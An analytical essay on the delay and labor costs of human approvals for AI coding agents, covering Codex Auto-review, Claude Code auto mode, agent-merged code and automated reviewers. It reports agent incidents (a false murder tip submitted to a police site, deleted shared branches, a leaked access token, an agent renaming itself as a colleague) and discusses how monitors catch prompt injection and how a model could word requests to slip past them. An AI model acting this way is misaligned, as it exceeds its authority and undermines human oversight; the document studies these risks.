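A late approval does almost no harm if no other task needs the result, anyone can undo the work, no deadline is close, and the work overlaps little with what others are changing. Suppose that agents summarize 200 old supplier contracts and nobody needs the summaries before the end of the quarter. A two-day wait can't cause a conflict, because the contracts don't change. Rejecting one summary doesn't affect the other 199. The reviewer can check each summary against its contract without remembering the previous one, and if they ask for a correction, the agent can reread that contract for a few cents.

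Small differences in the task would change this. If one of the contracts renews tomorrow, its summary is urgent. If the agents enter the terms into a table that other agents use to send payments, an error spreads while it awaits review, and the payments may be hard to reverse.

Code changes can conflict when many people and agents work on the same files, as they do in a busy project, but about 80% of the pairs of changes by a single agent product that Xu and colleagues tested merged without a textual conflict. Much routine coding may therefore be able to wait a day with little harm, provided that nobody is about to build on it.

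## What companies said and measured when they removed approvals

Between February and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described removing human approvals at two points in an agent's work. Both companies added automated reviewers to their coding products to approve individual commands, and one team at OpenAI let agents merge finished code without waiting for a person. Both gave reasons and published some figures that, with a few assumptions, allow a rough estimate of how much waiting and how much working time the approvals had taken.

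### Codex Auto-review

Until April 2026, people using Codex mainly chose between two modes. The default mode asked for approval whenever Codex needed to leave its sandbox, often for an ordinary network call or a simple script. Full Access mode removed both the prompts and the sandbox. Auto-review, which OpenAI released that month, keeps the sandbox but sends approval requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". When the reviewer refuses a request, it gives a reason, and the main agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. Three refusals in a row end the agent's turn. Users have to turn the feature on, and OpenAI added a command-line option for this in August (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026).

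*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. The paper illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user in the default mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative to 4 of the refused actions and asked the user about the other 3.

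Suppose a person needs 10 seconds to read and answer a prompt, and the agent waits five minutes in total for each answer.

| Mode | Stops for a person | Labor | Approval delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 720 | 2 hours | 60 hours |
| Auto-review | 3 | 30 seconds | 15 minutes |

At $90 an hour, the two hours of labor cost $180, so the delay costs more than the labor if an hour of stopped work is worth over $3. That threshold depends heavily on each stop lasting five minutes. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, people took a median of 47 seconds to answer an agent's question. At that speed, the 720 stops would total about 9 hours, and the delay would cost more than the labor only if an hour of stopped work were worth over $19.

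Two hours is also a low estimate of the labor, because it leaves out the time spent switching tasks. Prompts take little labor only if the user happens to be free when they appear. If every prompt interrupted a task that took 10 minutes to get back into, the 720 prompts would take 122 hours. A user who sat watching the agent would avoid the switching but couldn't do much else.

Running several agents at once makes the interruptions more frequent. If each action takes 10 seconds, an agent works for a little over two minutes between prompts, which fits the complaint by Trębacz and colleagues about agents halting "every few minutes". With a five-minute wait at each prompt, one agent prompts the user about every seven minutes. Four agents get four times as much done, but they prompt the user about every two minutes, which leaves hardly any uninterrupted time.

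OpenAI's stated reasons include security and productivity. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the prompts frustrated some users so much that they switched to Full Access mode. Others wrote rules that let too much through, and a sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command that began with "python". Others approved commands they didn't understand, because they were tired or lacked the expertise. The productivity complaint is mostly about delay, since the prompts often made long background sessions impossible. But the 200-fold reduction doesn't show whether delay or labor mattered more, because removing a prompt removes both.

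Auto-review restored a check for people who had been using Full Access mode. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat slower but more secure than that mode. OpenAI was therefore partly trying to win back users who had already removed every approval.

By the end of April, sessions with Auto-review accounted for more than half of the tokens that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. Long sessions use more tokens, so Auto-review may have been used in fewer than half of sessions. If sessions with Auto-review used four times as many tokens as other sessions, they could make up a fifth of all sessions and still account for half the tokens.

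### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although users who had chosen another default could keep it. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps.

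In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without any check beforehand. Anthropic explains that users can review the edits later through version control, the system that records every change to the code. This moves the human check on file edits from before the action to after it, much as commit-then-review does for finished changes. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

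Anthropic's main reason for auto mode varied. In March, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) emphasized delay, saying that with a prompt for every file write and command, "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic's engineering article on the design puts more weight on approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. When auto mode became the default in August, Anthropic argued mainly from safety, based on the experiment with paid testers, and also mentioned higher output.

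Many users had already removed some approvals themselves without waiting for a new default. A quarter of interactive sessions skipped permission checks, and by June about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode could not reduce waiting in sessions that had skipped every check.

These choices are better evidence than any announcement that prompts burden users, but they don't show whether the burden is labor or delay. A user who is tired of clicking and a user who wants to step away while the agent works would change the same setting. Anthropic's customers describe both problems in Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, said that employees no longer had to monitor their agents for hours, which saves labor. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll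 company Gusto, works with Claude in sessions of about 20 minutes and had no interest in overnight runs, but he still found prompts much slower than auto mode.

### What a 25% rise in output could mean

Anthropic reports that auto mode users in the teams and enterprises that adopted it shipped about 25% more pull requests. Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

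Suppose that auto mode caused the whole 25%, and that it removed eight ninths of the prompts for these users. Someone who ships 25% more pull requests spends 20% less time on each. If prompts took up a share p of the old time, then

p × 8/9 = 0.20

so p is about 0.23. Waiting for prompts and answering them would have taken up a little less than a quarter of the time it took to ship a change. That is a substantial cost, but more than three quarters of the time would have gone into other things, such as planning the work, running tests and reviewing the result.

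The true share may be much smaller, because people chose whether to use auto mode. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often, according to research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and they may also ship more changes whatever mode they use. Suppose that heavy users ship 10 pull requests a week, light users ship 5, and auto mode has no effect. If half of auto mode users are heavy users, but only a fifth of the others are, auto mode users would still average 7.5 pull requests a week and the others 6, a difference of 25%.

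The type of work could produce the same result. A developer with many small, well-defined fixes to make has more reason to use auto mode than one who spends a week on a difficult design, and also opens more pull requests. Anthropic gives no details of how it made the comparison.

The change of default in August allowed a better test, because it moved many people to auto mode on a known date without their asking, while Enterprise customers stayed on the old default for a while. Comparing how much each group's output changed after that date would remove much of the self-selection, but not all of it, since the two groups do different work.

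If the 25% increase is real, it also means more review. A developer who used to ship 12 pull requests a week would ship 15. At half an hour each, reading the three extra ones would take an hour and a half. Some of the time that auto mode saved on prompts would go into checking the extra code.

### An agent that worked until 5 a.m.

The clearest example of delay without labor comes from Nuro, a self-driving technology company. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Nuro's overnight agents work on problems with a measurable goal, such as improving the scores of its driving software. They propose a change, run experiments and continue based on the results.

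A single prompt soon after 10 p.m. would have cost almost the whole night.

Before auto mode existed, Zhou had built a substitute in which a small model approved about 90% of actions as routine and a person reviewed the sensitive ones through the messaging service Slack. This would save about 90% of the labor of approving actions during the day, but very little time at night. If one action in ten, at random, needs a person, an agent completes an average of nine before it stops.

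An agent can work through the night unattended only if prompts are extremely rare. In OpenAI's illustration, Codex asked the user about 3 of every 10,000 actions. At 10 seconds per action, an agent would stop about once every nine hours and have about a 47% chance of getting through a seven-hour night without stopping. Once most prompts are gone, removing the last few saves hardly any labor, but it can keep an agent from waiting all night for an answer.

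Zhou's complaint about daytime work was instead that he didn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". He usually has three or four sessions running at once. When one is waiting, the others keep running, so the clicking probably bothers him more than the waiting does.

The agents' finished work still has to wait for human review. Nuro's engineers review the overnight pull requests in the morning, and an Adobe team that uses agents to update pages on the company's website also reviews finished pull requests. Reviewing three changes at half an hour each would take someone at Nuro an hour and a half. Anthropic picked these customers to promote its product, so their experience shows what auto mode makes possible but doesn't show what a typical company gains.

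### The OpenAI team that made human review optional

One OpenAI team went further than either product. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team built an internal application from an empty repository under a rule that people would write none of the code. An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and opens a pull request. Codex then reviews its own work, requests reviews from other agents and revises the change until all the reviewing agents approve it. Human review is optional, and agents often merge their own changes.

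The team still reads some of the code, mostly after it merges. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo compares this to leading an organization of 500 engineers, where a manager samples the work to see where people are struggling. People still have to start each release and approve a basic test of the application before it goes to users. The team removed the approval before merging but kept one before release. Finding some mistakes late was acceptable because a bad merge didn't reach users immediately.

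The team merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months. It began with three engineers and grew to seven, and Lopopolo puts the average at 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. If each review took half an hour, each engineer would spend 1.75 hours a day reviewing, or 22% of an eight-hour day. That is a lot of time, but many teams could manage it.

Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) gives the same 3.5 changes per engineer as a weekly figure, which can't be right. At that rate, merging 1,500 changes in five months would have taken about 20 engineers. At 3.5 a day, it would have taken about four, which fits a team that grew from three to seven.

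Lopopolo told Latent Space that the team's load rose to 5 to 10 pull requests per engineer per day in January 2026, after a new model came out. Tessl reports 70 pull requests a week with a later model.

| Stage | Pull requests per engineer per day | Time to review them at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first five months | 3.5 | 1.75 hours |
| January 2026, with GPT-5.2 | 5 to 10 | 2.5 to 5 hours |
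| With GPT-5.5 | 14 | 7 hours |

The team made review optional well before it reached 14 pull requests a day, a rate at which reviewing them all would have left the engineers almost no time for other work. Tessl says that pull requests began to exceed what the team could review when the third engineer joined, so either each review took longer than half an hour or the engineers weren't willing to spend a fifth of their day on reviews.

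Skipping review may have saved little labor at first. The team used to spend every Friday, or 8 hours of a 40-hour week, cleaning up the agents' poor code, and reviewing 3.5 changes a day would have taken 8.75 hours a week. Some of the cleanup would have been necessary even with careful review, because small inconsistencies build up across changes that each look fine. Still, on these figures the main early gain was probably faster merging. The team saved more labor when it automated the cleanup. Background agents now look for code that breaks the team's rules and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

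### "Waiting is expensive"

Lopopolo calls human time and attention the team's one truly scarce resource, and says that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". These two reasons seem to point in different directions.

The two statements are consistent if delay is the cost the team notices and a shortage of reviewers' attention causes that delay. The remark also applies to automatic tests, since it comes from a passage on merge rules in general. The passage explains that when a test fails at random, the team often deals with it in a later run instead of holding up the change.

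Lopopolo adds that such loose rules would be irresponsible for a team with low output. A team that merges two changes a week loses little by waiting an hour for each, and its engineers have time to read both.

By April the team had more trouble with switching between sessions than with waiting. Lopopolo told Latent Space that at 5 to 10 pull requests a day, moving between active sessions left him "pretty tapped out" by evening. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) say in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions. With more, people forgot which session was doing what, and their productivity fell.

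The team's solution was Symphony, a system that assigns an agent to every open task on a project board and restarts any agent that stalls. Agents also repair merge conflicts and rerun unreliable tests, so a late merge uses computing power instead of an engineer's time. Lopopolo wants human review to take little effort. The agent attaches a video of the new feature working, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the change. The system discards rejected work and starts again, so nobody spends time correcting it.

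Lopopolo's ideal is to open a laptop twice a day and answer yes or no. If the two sessions were 12 hours apart, a finished change would wait six hours on average. Lopopolo's willingness to accept that delay suggests that waiting was a problem mainly while agents needed people in the middle of their tasks, and that it mattered much less once they could finish alone.

Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that some teams at OpenAI landed six times as many pull requests (a 500% increase) in their first three weeks with Symphony. A team that had spent an hour a day reading changes would need six hours a day to read them all with the same care. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that people review the results, but most teams must now be reviewing changes more briefly or reviewing only some of them. Three weeks is too short to show how much repair the extra code will need.

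The team is unusual even within OpenAI. Lopopolo warns that its methods depend on a repository built for agents from the start and shouldn't be expected to work elsewhere without a similar investment. In July, *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) reported that weekly pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the fourth quarter and that review could quickly become the bottleneck. But Srikanth presents Codex's code reviews as an addition to a team's other checks, and any approvals a project requires before a merge still apply.

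### Prompts and finished work

At 10 seconds each, answering all 720 prompts in OpenAI's illustration would take two hours, as long as reviewing four pull requests. A company that mainly wanted to save working time could save as much by skipping those four reviews and keeping the prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic instead automated the prompts in their products and left customers to review finished code. This fits the idea that delay and interruption were the main problems with prompts. A finished change may wait much longer than five minutes for review, but the agent isn't stuck mid-task while it waits.

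Other explanations also fit. A classifier can judge a single command more easily than a reviewer, human or automated, can judge a whole design. People also catch few dangerous commands, so the prompts provided less benefit for the delay and labor they added. The agent-only team is better evidence for the labor explanation, because the reading it avoided would have grown from under two hours a day to seven.

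The reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave can't establish whether delay or labor led them to remove approvals. Both companies sell coding agents and gain if customers leave those agents running for longer. "Safer than clicking through prompts" is also a more attractive reason to publish than "our users hated the prompts", even if both are true. Both companies wrote their explanations after deciding, and neither tried keeping the prompts for some users, making sure the prompts were answered quickly, and seeing whether those users still turned them off. If they did, the labor or the interruptions would be a more likely reason than the delay.

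Users still often correct agents after a piece of work is done. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted an agent in only 3.5% to 5.2% of its turns but pushed back on the result after about 46% of their requests. They pushed back about as often when they left all the code writing to the agent. Fewer approvals during the work therefore don't necessarily mean less human checking overall, although pushing back on a result that looks wrong is easier than reading all of it.

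Checking an agent's work afterward also covers different things than approving its actions beforehand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. Anthropic's record of past incidents includes an agent that deleted branches from a shared repository and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A reviewer who read only the finished pull request could approve it without learning of either incident.

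## Which changes to review save time, which save labor, and what they risk

A company that wants to keep human review can still change how many reviewers it has, what they read first, and whether the agent waits for them. The table lists the usual effects of six such changes.

| Change | Approval delay | Review labor | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | Falls, most of all if the current ones are nearly always busy | Same per task, plus more paid idle time | Fewer if reviewers had been rushing |
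| Priority order | Falls for urgent work and rises for the rest | Same | Fewer if reviewers run out of time and likely errors come first |
| Review after the action | Disappears | Same, plus cleaning up | Same number, but each does harm until someone finds it |
| Sampling after the action | Disappears | Falls to the share sampled | Rise almost as fast as labor falls |
| Sending only risky cases to people | Falls on average, but not always for the cases people see | Falls, though the remaining cases take longer | Rise by the errors that look safe |
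| Automated reviewers | Falls to seconds or minutes | Falls to the cases they refuse | Fewer for plainly dangerous commands, uncertain for finished code |

### More reviewers and a better order

Adding reviewers shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. Changing the order of review adds no labor, but the best order depends on the goal. Reviewing urgent requests first, as Begeman recommends, reduces the harm from waiting. Reviewing the items most likely to be wrong first catches more errors when reviewers can't read everything. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a paper on correcting two datasets of logical formulas, uses the second order. An AI judge checks each formula. People start with the formulas for which the judge's output was unreadable, then review those it left undecided and those it marked wrong. They review the ones it marked right only if they have time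 left. Accuracy rose most per share of formulas reviewed in the first groups.

Suppose 10 of 100 changes contain an error and a reviewer has time for 20. A random 20 would include two of the flawed changes on average. If ranking the changes by suspicion puts seven flawed ones in the first 20, the reviewer sees seven for the same labor. This order can conflict with the one that reduces delay most, though, because the most suspicious change may be one that nobody is waiting for.

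### Review after the action

If an agent acts first and a person reviews the work later, the review takes the same labor, but any mistake is in effect during the 16 hours the agent would otherwise have spent waiting.

Waiting costs something on every change, but exposure costs something only on the flawed ones. Letting the agent go first is cheaper if

Delay cost rate × wait > error rate × (hourly harm × wait + permanent harm)

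Suppose an hour of delay costs $1, 2% of changes are flawed, and a flawed change does $20 of harm an hour until someone fixes it. With a 16-hour wait, approval beforehand costs $16 per change in delay, and review afterward costs $6.40 in expected harm. If each flawed change also does $1,000 of damage that nobody can undo, the expected harm rises to $26.40 and the agent should wait. (The comparison covers only errors that the reviewer would catch. The others do the same harm either way.)

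People may not review an agent's action until months later. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), which cites TechCrunch. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after Claude sent it; the October date comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

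The made-up murder tip did little damage. The police had never received it and found it in the site's records, labeled as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including the submission of a sensitive form on a real website, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. But later review did not contribute to the good outcome in Philadelphia. A person who saw the form before submission would have needed only seconds to recognize the tip as made up, whereas 81 days later Anthropic could only tell the police.

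Undoing an agent's work can also take more than restoring the agent to an earlier state. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Restoring the agent's state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. In the paper's opening example, an agent in a simulated company was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a file was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would have left the account with the wrong name.

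The first error in these runs typically came after about 18% of the steps. So a reviewer who reads only the finished result would often find a mistake that most of the work already depends on.

Anthropic has since combined an automated check before the action with human review afterward in one area. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a testing environment and unexpected internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The delay matters little because a test can stop without harming anyone. The Philadelphia tip might not have triggered this classifier, though, since the model was supposed to be using websites.

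### Sampling

Unlike review after the action, sampling saves labor. Suppose a team merges 500 changes a month, each takes half an hour to read, and 2% are seriously flawed. Reading all of them takes 250 hours, and reading one in ten takes 25. But the sample of 50 will contain only one of the ten flawed changes on average, and has about a one in three chance of containing none.

A small sample is much more likely to reveal a fault that repeats. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that check customers' identities for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the agents were following an outdated policy and putting customers through checks that were no longer needed. Such a fault affects many cases, so an auditor could notice it after reading a few of them.

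Sampling therefore suits work where a single error does little harm but a pattern of errors would matter. It also lets a company estimate how often its automated reviewer is wrong, although detecting rare mistakes takes large samples, as Lijo's 352 drafts in a row illustrate.

### Sending only risky cases to people

In the identity-checking system, the agents settled about four in five cases on the same day, where manual processing had taken several days. People handled the rest. Guda and colleagues model the average time for such a system as

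Mean completion time = automated time + share sent to people × human wait

The human wait here is the time from referral to decision. The model has no measured values, so suppose that the automated part takes 10 minutes, 20% of cases are referred to people, and the human wait is 48 hours. The mean is then about 9.8 hours, but no case takes close to that time, because 80% take 10 minutes and the other 20% take about two days.

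Making the agent twice as fast would save only five minutes. Sending 15% of cases to people instead of 20% would save 2.4 hours on average, and halving the human wait would save 4.8. With a lower referral rate, customers whose cases still go to a person would wait just as long unless the queue also got shorter.

Filtering out easy requests often shortens the wait for review, because fewer referrals leave reviewers with more free time. Take a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time with reviews that average half an hour, so that requests wait an average of 9.5 hours. Removing a fifth of the requests at random would cut the wait to about 1.6 hours. A filter would cut it less, because it removes the easy requests. If those would have taken 10 minutes each, the remaining reviews average 35 minutes, the reviewer is still busy 89% of the time, and the wait falls only to about 4.6 hours.

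Guda and colleagues also argue that limits on outside services, not the number of reviewers, determine how many cases such a system can handle. This seems too optimistic, because review labor still grows in proportion to volume. If one case in five goes to a person, reviewers handle 200 cases out of 1,000 and 2,000 out of 10,000. In this example, selective routing lets the same reviewers support at most five times as many cases as they could if they reviewed every one, and fewer if the cases sent to them are the slow ones.

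### Errors that look safe

Routing saves labor by trusting the filter. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a system that screens agents' work before a more expensive AI review, separates two ways in which the filter can be wrong. It can send acceptable work to the reviewer, which wastes a review, or it can release work that contains an error, which the reviewer will then never see. The share sent for review is

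Share reviewed = π × r + (1 − π) × f

where π is the share of work that contains an error, r is the share of that flawed work the filter flags, and f is the share of acceptable work it flags by mistake. The errors released without review are π × (1 − r).

Suppose that 10% of changes have a defect, and that the filter flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. Only 13.5% of changes then go to a person, and 1% of all changes go out with a defect that no person had a chance to catch. How much worse this is than full review depends on how many defects the reviewers catch. If they catch 39% of the defects they see, as participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' Python tasks, full review lets through 61 of every 100 defects, and filtered review lets through 65 with over 80% fewer reviews. If they catch 95%, the filter raises the number from 5 to about 15.

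How well a filter works depends on whether the agent is less confident in the cases it gets wrong, and accuracy alone doesn't measure that. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type, the agent read an intensive-care patient's record and decided whether the patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated its confidence, and cases below a threshold went to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

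GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had similar accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet the same target of 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. A randomly chosen correct answer from Sonnet 5 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. At half an hour per reviewed case, 100 audits a day would take 19.6 hours of review with GPT-5.4 and 14.8 with Sonnet 5.

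The reliability of the whole system is

Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × success of review

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that clinicians' review gets 90% of cases right. On that assumption both systems exceeded the target, with 85.6% for Sonnet 5 and 82.8% for GPT-5.4. The Sonnet 5 result implies that about 84% of its unreviewed audits were correct, so roughly 11% of all its audits would have been wrong and unchecked. GPT-5.4's policy would fail to qualify if review were right less than about 80% of the time, and Sonnet 5's if it were right less than about 68% of the time. Given what other studies have found about how much people miss, the difference between these thresholds may matter more than the 4.8 hours.

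The share of cases that must be reviewed to meet a single target is also noisy. Two other systems were equally accurate, but the one with the better confidence signal needed almost twice as much review, 61.9% compared with 33.9%. That system could use only a few thresholds, and the nearest one overshot the target by 11 points. One of Google's models gave only five different confidence levels across all its cases, and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

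A company can get a better signal of which outputs to trust by spending more on computing. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) compared two ways of ranking an agent's diagnoses by how far to trust them. Running the complete consultation five times per case and checking whether the answers agreed worked much better than using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. If a run costs 76 cents, as GPT-5's did on GDPval, five cost $3.80. A reviewer paid $90 an hour costs that much for about two and a half minutes, so the extra runs are worthwhile if they save more reading time than that per case.

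Asking the same model to reconsider takes less labor than asking a person, but it may achieve nothing. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model decided which papers belonged in eight reviews of drug research. It was unsure about 22% of them on average. When it reconsidered those papers with additional information, it changed none of its decisions. The paper recommends sending such cases to a person.

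### Assembled's automated reviewer

Assembled, which sells customer-support software, combined selective routing with an automated reviewer, as its co-founder John Wang describes in *Code review bottlenecks*, an August 2026 post on the company's blog. After the company adopted coding agents, its engineers felt they were working much faster, but they were merging only slightly more changes. The median time to first review had risen from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to more than 16 hours in May 2026. The same number of reviewers had to read changes that were on average 2.5 times as large as before, and engineers regularly split a project into a stack of 20 changes.

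Assembled first let software approve changes that only added or edited tests. This was safe, but only a handful of changes a week qualified, so it made no visible difference. The company then built a reviewer that could approve ordinary changes. Codex and Claude Code each review the change separately, and a third agent reads both reviews and applies the company's policy. To be approved, a change must have a good description and evidence that it works, follow existing patterns in the code, and stay under 1,000 lines. It must not touch billing, permissions or the handling of passwords and keys. A person must review any change that doesn't meet these conditions.

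At first, the team that owned the policy also read every change and compared its decision with the software's. It found the initial policy far too strict. Engineers who got two refusals tended to stop asking, which saved no review time. The team loosened the policy and gradually replaced its full checks with regular audits.

In the three weeks after the automated reviewer launched to the whole engineering team, automatic approvals grew to 43% of merges. The median automated review took eight minutes and used about $3.57 of computing per attempt. A half-hour human review at $90 an hour costs $45, so the automated reviewer saves enough labor to cover its computing cost if it approves at least 8% of the changes it reviews. Each approval also avoids a wait of many hours.

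Merges rose to 2.4 times the level before the agents. Lines of code rose 2.8 times, so engineers weren't just splitting the same work into more merges. Refactoring, which tidies code without changing what it does, rose 7.5 times. Wang explains that engineers used to hesitate before asking a colleague to read a small improvement, but stopped hesitating when a quick answer was almost certain.

The automated reviewer generally didn't approve changes of 600 lines or more, yet 3.5 times as many of these got merged, and the 90th-percentile wait held steady. If human reviewers had been as busy as before, that many more large changes should have made the queue much longer. Wang's explanation is that people were no longer answering small requests all day, so they could concentrate on the changes that needed them.

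The arithmetic suggests that concentration mattered at least as much as hours. Suppose that people used to approve 100 changes a week, 20 of them large. If the 43% and the 2.4 apply to the same weeks, the total is now 240, of which software approves 103 and people approve 137. About 70 of those 137 are large, so people approve 67 smaller changes instead of 80. Skipping 13 small reviews can't free enough time for 50 large ones. The relief was greater compared with May, when the flood of small agent-written changes also went to people, but reviewers still seem to be getting through more work than they did before the agents. (The 20 is invented.)

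Reviewers may have kept the wait steady by concentrating better, but they may also have had easier work. The policy encouraged engineers to put screenshots and test results at the top of each change, including those that people review, and engineers also broke large changes into smaller units. Reviewers may also have read less carefully, which would keep the wait steady too.

Wang points out that these observations come from a rollout, not a randomized trial. The comparison with the period before the agents mixes the effects of the agents and the new reviewer, but Wang says merges had risen only slightly before the reviewer was introduced, so the reviewer is the likelier cause of most of the increase. Newer models may also have written better code by the summer. Assembled could have separated these causes by giving the automated reviewer to a random half of its teams for a month and comparing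 how many large changes each half merged.

The early signs on quality are good. Customers and staff reported 27% fewer bugs per week, and reverts stayed at 0.8% of changes. But with 2.4 times as many merges, there were also about 2.4 times as many reverts, and each one takes some work. Bugs can take months to appear, and Wang says the period is too short to be conclusive.

### What automated reviewers miss

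OpenAI tested Codex Auto-review on artificial examples of overeager actions, such as sending data where the user hadn't intended or weakening security settings. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of them. On MonitoringBench, a hard set of agent runs, it caught 96.1%. It also refused 99.3% of actions that came from the most dangerous kinds of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The rate falls to 90.2% when deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed actions because they weren't serious enough.

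Auto-review sees only requests to leave the sandbox. A model hiding its intentions could word a request to look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. In Yang and colleagues' outside tests, where the limits on what the agent could do were often unwritten, automated reviewers let through far more than one in ten.

Anthropic asked the safety company Apollo Research to attack its auto mode classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against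 treating 7% as the miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, used 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without the classifier, so the test shows little about how much the classifier helps. The effect of an automated reviewer is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with Full Access and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since that test. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems.

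Finished code is harder to judge than a command. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI deliberately let its automated code reviewer miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. A comment is worth making only if

P(correct) × cost saved > cost of checking it + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Someone has to check each comment, so a reviewer that flagged everything would use up the labor it was supposed to save. When the tool commented on changes written entirely by Codex, the author altered the code after 46% of the comments, compared with 53% for changes by people. In a test on known bugs, it also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human code, which is a disadvantage for a tool whose main job will be to check what agents write. The test included only problems that people had already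 confirmed, so it doesn't measure how many bugs everyone had missed. OpenAI also warns that teams may start to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects, from before the projects used AI reviewers until after they had begun using AI agents as reviewers. In projects that adopted AI gradually or moved quickly to agents, reviews started by an agent or involving several agents reached a decision faster than reviews by people alone. But review quality didn't improve, and most combinations of people and AI carried a higher risk of poor review practice than review by people alone.

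Zhong and colleagues measured speed as days per thousand lines, which makes large changes look faster. A 2,000-line change that takes two days scores one day per thousand lines, while a 200-line change that takes one day scores five. Agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes, so some of their apparent speed may come from the size of the changes.

This study measures quality by the absence of six warning signs in the review process, not by the number of bugs. One warning sign is a change of more than 500 lines, which again counts against the reviews that agents take part in. Another is the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. An automated reviewer that reads every change would trigger that warning however good it was.

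A pull request shows the sixth sign, a lack of review, only if nobody but its author took part, and an AI reviewer counts as taking part. In the popular projects Duma and colleagues examined, agents were the only reviewers of 59% of the agent-written pull requests with any recorded review. None of those would count as lacking review, even if no person had read them.
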